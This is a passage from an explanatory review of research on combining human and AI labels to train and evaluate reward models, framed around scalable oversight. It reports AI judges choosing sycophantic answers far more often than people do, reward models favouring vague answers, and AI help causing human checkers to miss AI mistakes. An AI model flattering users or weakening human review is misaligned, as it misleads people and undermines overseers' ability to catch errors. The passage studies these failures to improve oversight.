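At least one of the six language models they tried passed on nine of their ten datasets. But the test requires the same people to label every item, and preference data usually comes from a large crowd in which each person labels a few pairs. Omar and colleagues therefore draw three human labels per item at random, replace one with the AI's label, and compare the agreement among the three labels before and after the swap. The AI passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. In simulations with 100 items, this test accepted 88% of AI judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that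 were less accurate.

Current models are popular as judges, but they often fail this test. The researchers tested 18 of them, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. On MultiPref, replacing one annotator with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the agreement from 0.28 to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra instead lowered it to 0.24.

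They recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. This threshold rules out most of the preference sets for generated images, video and speech, where checking the judge would be most useful.

A judge that passes the check can still be unfair in a parity test, because it may match a typical annotator overall but favor the style that the mixed-label model learned from a similar AI. The developer should run the check on answers from the two language models being compared and see which one benefits from the judge's errors.

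### Failures that an average hides

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* separately measures reward models' preferences for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, the researchers used 100 questions. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten and should differ mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

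Four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset disagreed with the human majority on an average of 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 15% for list formatting but more than 50% for vagueness and jargon. Three AI judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the sycophantic answer in 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the losing answer had one of these features added. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length. It rose by 4.7 points on list formatting and 3.8 on sycophancy, though with 100 pairs per feature, changes that small may be due to chance. The average RewardBench score hardly changed, so a developer comparing the models by that score alone would have missed that they favored vague answers far less often after fine-tuning.

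If vagueness is the deciding factor in 2% of a test set's pairs, a 22.8-point change in accuracy on those pairs changes overall accuracy by less than half a point, well within a 1-point margin.

Showing parity therefore requires a separate test for each known weakness. If the two models again differ on 15% of pairs, showing a loss of under 5 points takes about 370 pairs per feature. With that many pairs, a mixed-label model that truly matches on all five features has an 80% chance of passing each test, but only about a one-in-three chance of passing all five. Raising the chance of passing all five to 80% takes about 675 pairs per feature. These tests cover only the weaknesses the developer has thought of, so a random sample of the pairs on which the two models differ is also worth reading.

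### Combining a few human judgments with many AI ones

The prediction-powered correction described earlier for training also works for evaluation. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) used it to estimate what share of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labeled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet reduced it to 3.50, about what 49 human-labeled queries would have given.

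The AI judgments cost $946, which is expensive for replacing 19 human-labeled queries. But Divekar found that 3,000 AI-judged queries gave nearly the same precision as 60,000, which would cut the cost to about $50. As in training, the estimate is unbiased only if the human-labeled queries come from the same population as the rest. Even then, it is only approximately unbiased, because the judge's weight is tuned on the same 30 labels.

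Parity tests on trained language models raise another difficulty if the votes come from a site like Arena, which chooses the models to compare partly based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to this case by dividing each vote's contribution by the probability that the site chose that pair of models. With enough votes, the method's confidence intervals are guaranteed to be valid even if the judge is biased. The method also gives a useless judge almost no weight, so in large samples its estimates are at least as precise as those from human votes alone.

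Human votes are still necessary, though. Sargent and colleagues prove that with an imperfect judge, the site must keep comparing some models at random, however many AI judgments it has. Their experiments are partly or wholly simulated, and the largest cost saving, 53%, comes from synthetic data. Human votes alone can leave much uncertainty. In October 2026, the model at the top of Arena's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

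A developer can apply the correction to the 1,400 disputed pairs in the accuracy test. If an AI judge agrees with people on 80% of such pairs and can label many more of them, about 900 human labels are enough. But two reward models probably disagree mostly on hard pairs, where a judge will do worse. At 68% agreement, the developer would still need about 1,200 human labels.

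## Whether mixed labeling extends oversight or only cuts its cost

The best possible result of a parity test is a tie, which would mean that the developer saved money without losing quality. Many researchers also hope that human oversight, which here means people's ability to tell good AI answers from bad ones and train on the difference, will keep working when the answers become too long or difficult for people to check.

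The usual term, scalable oversight, covers both aims. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, use "amplified oversight" for supervising AI that outperforms human experts, because "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of inputs. Mixed labeling could help in three ways:

- The same money covers more pairs.
- AI labels take care of the routine pairs, so experts can spend longer on each pair they label and label it better.
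- The reward model learns to judge answers that people can't judge.

The experiments described so far mostly concern whether mixed labeling saves money. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues for more attention to the common case in which a person could judge an AI's action given enough time, but the developer can't afford that time for every action. For example, a reviewer can work through everything a coding agent did before it submitted a change, but not for thousands of changes a day. Mixed labeling has a much better chance of solving this problem than of helping people oversee actions they couldn't judge at any price.

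### Many quick labels or a few careful ones

Suppose a developer has 250 hours of specialist time, enough for 5,000 labels at three minutes each or 500 at thirty. If quick labels are right 70% of the time, careful ones are right 95% of the time, and all errors are random, then by the formula used earlier for rule labels, the quick set is equivalent to 5,000 × 0.4², or 800, perfect labels and the careful set to 500 × 0.9², or 405. The quick set is better unless its accuracy falls below about 64%.

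Quick labels can have systematic errors that only careful labels can correct. For example, if a fluent answer with a wrong dose fools most people who read it for three minutes, 5,000 quick labels will teach the reward model to prefer it.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) measures the trade-off on yes-or-no questions with known answers. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, made by a very small language model, at $0.10. They trained Llama 3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best split at each budget.

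| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak share of all labels at the best split |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mixing weak and correct labels helped only at mid-range budgets. At $257, the best split works out to roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so the correct labels made up a tenth of the set but took more than half the budget. At $4,097, weak labels were a waste of money.

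The middle range may shrink as models improve. On a test of general knowledge, larger models needed fewer correct labels, and ten were enough for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to reach 92%. Shlegeris had similarly suggested that the best way to train very capable models might be to use far fewer, far more expensive labels.

These experiments understate the cost of weak labels. The small model that produced the labels was trained on 8,000 correct answers, which would have cost $8,000 at the stated price. Mallen and Belrose also note that they tested only yes-or-no classification, and that it is unclear how well their tasks resemble ones that challenge human experts.

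### Why a perfect mixture stops at human judgment

The argument that mixed labeling only cuts costs is that the debiased loss and learned weights both aim to reproduce human labels. Xia and colleagues define an AI labeler as biased whenever its preference probabilities differ from people's, so people are unbiased by definition. If people prefer the wrong answer to some kind of question, a method that works perfectly will reproduce that preference.

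In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 online workers judge 3,957 items with known answers, in tasks such as detecting deception and spotting unsafe plans. The most common answer among three workers was right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The workers' answer was right and Sonnet's wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. If a developer treated the workers' answers as the truth and corrected Sonnet's labels to match them perfectly, the corrections would fix the 12.7% and spoil the 15.5%, lowering accuracy from 65.3% to 62.5%.

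The argument has less force for matters of taste. Patients can't be wrong about which of two explanations they find clearer in the way a doctor can be wrong about a dose. Jain and colleagues similarly say that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences.

Random human errors are also less of a limit, because they average out. In the same paper, online workers checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The majority answer was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. A reward model trained on many similar pairs averages over its labelers in much the same way, so it can be more accurate than any one of them.

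### What a few expert labels can steer

Whether mixed labeling does more than cut cost also depends on whose judgment it reproduces. A hospital may have an unlimited supply of AI labels but only 500 labels from specialists, far too few to train on alone. If the specialist labels can guide the AI labels, the reward model applies specialist judgment to 50,000 pairs that specialists would never have time to read. Zhu and colleagues' conditions for useful proxies describe when this is sure to work, and Skywork's human-guided judges are a practical version of the approach.

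Experts can also guide AI annotators through written rules. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) puts limited expert judgment into a codebook, a set of written definitions that the annotators follow. Each expert decision can then apply to many later cases, and other people can read the codebook and object to it.

All of this applies the experts' judgment to more cases without going beyond it. The best evidence that a model can outperform its labelers comes from weak-to-strong training, in which a larger model learns from a smaller one's labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports 180 such experiments. Before training, the larger models averaged 75.1% accuracy and their labelers 79.2%. After training on the labelers' answers, the larger models reached 82.5%. They correctly answered 71.9% of the test questions that their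 labelers got wrong but that the same models got right when trained on correct answers.

So a model doesn't have to copy its labelers' mistakes, which weakens the claim that a mixture can do no better than the people behind it. But the gains were larger when the two models initially made different mistakes. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for differences in accuracy. The labelers were also small language models, not people. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in a simplified setting, mixing two biased sources generally doesn't approach the right answer, no matter how much data there is.

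For a reward model to reliably judge what people can't, the human labels therefore have to be right on hard pairs, and the AI's errors have to show up in the small human sample. People and the AI must also not make the same errors, and training a language model against the reward model must not push the language model toward the errors that remain.

### How often people are right on hard pairs

Online workers do poorly on hard questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on difficult items from several fields. On 952 test items, the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, people scored 12.5% and the model 19.3%. Specialists would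 do better in their own fields, so these figures apply more to crowdsourced labels than to labels from a hospital's specialists.

People can still help if the developer knows where the AI is weak. In the fact-checking study, the AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences overall, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where it was least confident. The human majority was right on 71.3% of those. Sending just these sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

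That worked because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. The same approach gained only 0.4 points in the experiments of Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, whose model was often confident when it was wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source. Even when they used the test data to pick the best routing rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and AI answers.

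### What AI help does to human labels

An AI assistant might help people who struggle to label. The table shows how much AI help changed the accuracy of human answers in three studies, in percentage points, when the AI's own answer was right and when it was wrong.

| Help that people received | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence, no verdict (Jain and colleagues) | +4.0 | +8.0 | +2.5, not significant |
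| The AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) | +9.9 | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant |
| The AI's three likeliest answers, in random order (Shi and colleagues) | −0.8 | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| The task split into parts, with the AI filling in most of them (Shi and colleagues) | +2.0 | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The top two rows cover only items on which the AI had low confidence. The last column matters most for oversight, because a human label that repeats an AI's mistake can't correct it. Shi's workers were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong when they had no help, but on only 20.6% when they saw its three candidate answers. The share of all items on which people could correct Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%, while their overall accuracy hardly changed. They also became worse at recognizing unsafe plans, falling from 89.7% to 81.2%.

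The researchers caution that they collected the conditions separately, so the comparisons don't prove that the help caused the drop. Their assistants also had no web search, which the comparison models had on two of the datasets.

Jain and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they showed workers more of the AI's output. Workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly, up from 71.3%, but did significantly worse than unaided workers on the ones it got wrong. Showing only the evidence avoided this drop. Assigning the low-confidence sentences to evidence-assisted workers raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

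Some of that gain over 89.3% may have come from practice. The same pool of workers had done more fact-checking by the time of the assisted round, and in a later round the AI combined with unaided workers reached 90.3%. Showing workers evidence no longer helped in that round, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables that an AI had already labeled, and those with a more favorable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected. Accuracy was 68% when people had to enter corrections and 66% when they didn't.

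Showing annotators the AI's choice will therefore probably inflate the agreement rate, a risk that ByteDance's pre-ranked answers also carry. Having people judge each pair before they see any AI verdict is safer. Skywork's annotators may also have been less independent because they worked with AI tools throughout.

### Errors that AI models share with each other and with people

A second AI judge is an even weaker check than it seems, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, tested on questions that usually had more options, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. More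 accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure compares their actual agreement with what independent models would show:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 80% of five-option questions would agree on 65% if they were independent. If they agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4. (The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of just their choices.) Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

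These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, but the pattern continues. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models estimate quantities. Their errors on individual items correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 by the measures least sensitive to extreme values. Voting among several AI judges would therefore leave much of their shared error in place.

People are a better check on AI than other models are. In Shi's data, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. But human and AI errors were still far from independent. The human workers and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of items, whereas independent errors would have coincided on 13%. Some of this overlap reflects difficult items, but it weakens a human check all the same. The workers missed 63% of Sonnet's mistakes even without seeing its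 answers.

### A mistake that the specialists miss

Suppose a medical reward model has 500 specialist labels on randomly chosen pairs and 50,000 AI labels, a human share of about 1% of all pairs. The labels have three problems:

| Problem | Share of pairs | AI-labeled pairs | Specialist-labeled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI judge favors long answers | 20% | 10,000 | 100 |
| The AI judge confuses two drugs with similar names | 0.2% | 100 | 1 |
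| Specialists overlook that one answer ignores the patient's kidney function | 4% | 2,000 | 20 |

Mixed labeling handles errors like the preference for long answers well. A hundred specialist labels are enough to reveal that preference, and the developer can then correct 10,000 AI labels. Specialists would also recognize the drug confusion, but there is a 37% chance that none of their 500 pairs contains it. Finding it takes targeted labels or a larger sample.

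The kidney problem is different because more labels from the same specialists won't help. Suppose specialists choose the answer that ignores kidney function in 60% of these pairs because it is shorter and gives one definite dose, while the AI judge chooses the safe answer in 80%.

The methods that follow the specialists most closely do worst here. Pooling the labels would give the safe answer an average probability of about 0.80, and the reward model would learn the right order. The debiased loss would lower this to 0.40 on average. With only 20 specialist labels, the correction would be noisy, but it would put the unsafe answer first about three times in four. Learned weights would also make the result worse by reducing the influence of the AI's correct labels.

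Reinforcement learning could then turn a small error in the reward model into a common fault in the language model's answers. A 60% preference corresponds to a score advantage of 0.41. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, fully optimized training multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(score advantage / penalty strength). At a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of an answer that ignores kidney function rise by a factor of about 58. If 5% of the language model's answers to such questions had this fault before training, about 75% would have it afterward. If the specialists had been indifferent between the two kinds of answer, the advantage would have been zero and the share would have stayed at about 5%.

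One useful warning sign is that the AI and the specialists would disagree on about 11 of the 20 kidney pairs. A developer who assumes the specialists are right will count these as AI errors. Sending the pairs to a pharmacist, with the relevant evidence but not the AI's verdict, could reveal the specialists' mistake. If the AI had learned the same preference as the specialists, this sign would be missing. The agreement rate would look good, and the reward model would pass a parity test because the human-trained model would have the same fault.

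### An experiment to tell the claims apart

An experiment on medical answers could separate the three claims if the researchers knew which answer in each test pair was right without relying on the labelers. They could plant an error in one of the two answers and use a pilot with other specialists to sort the errors into those that specialists find in three minutes, those they find only in thirty, and those they usually miss even then. Laboratory values or dose calculations would show that the missed errors are real.

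The last group is the hardest to build. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) suggests substituting tasks where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. In medicine, for example, general practitioners could provide the labels, and specialists could confirm which errors the general practitioners had missed.

The researchers would train five reward models. One would use only 5,000 quick human labels and another only 500 careful ones, with each set taking 250 hours. A third would use only 50,000 AI labels. The last two would combine those AI labels with either the quick set or the careful set.

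| Claim | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The same money covers more pairs | On errors that labelers find quickly, quick labels plus AI labels beat quick labels alone |
| Experts' time produces better labels | On errors that take thirty minutes to find, careful labels plus AI labels beat quick labels plus AI labels |
| The reward model judges what people can't | On errors that labelers miss, careful labels plus AI labels beat both careful labels alone and AI labels alone |

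The comparison with AI labels alone is essential in the last row. If mixed labels and AI labels alone give equal accuracy there, the AI judge could already recognize these errors and the human labels added nothing. Mixed labels could do better, because human labels might remove the judge's preference for long answers, so that its medical knowledge determines the rest. That seems the most plausible way for mixed labeling to extend oversight beyond what the labelers can judge. If two reward models choose different answers on 30% of the pairs in a group, the group needs about 240 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy.

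The experiment could also test how AI help affects the labelers. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts first rated teaching videos without AI help, then rated them again after seeing an AI's scores, 26 of which the researchers had replaced with deliberate errors. Medical labelers could do the same with pairs, and the researchers would count how often they switched from a correct first choice to the AI's wrong one.

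Finally, the researchers should train a language model against each of the five reward models and count how often each planted kind of error appears in its answers at several stages of training. Accuracy on the test pairs wouldn't show whether training makes a particular error more common.
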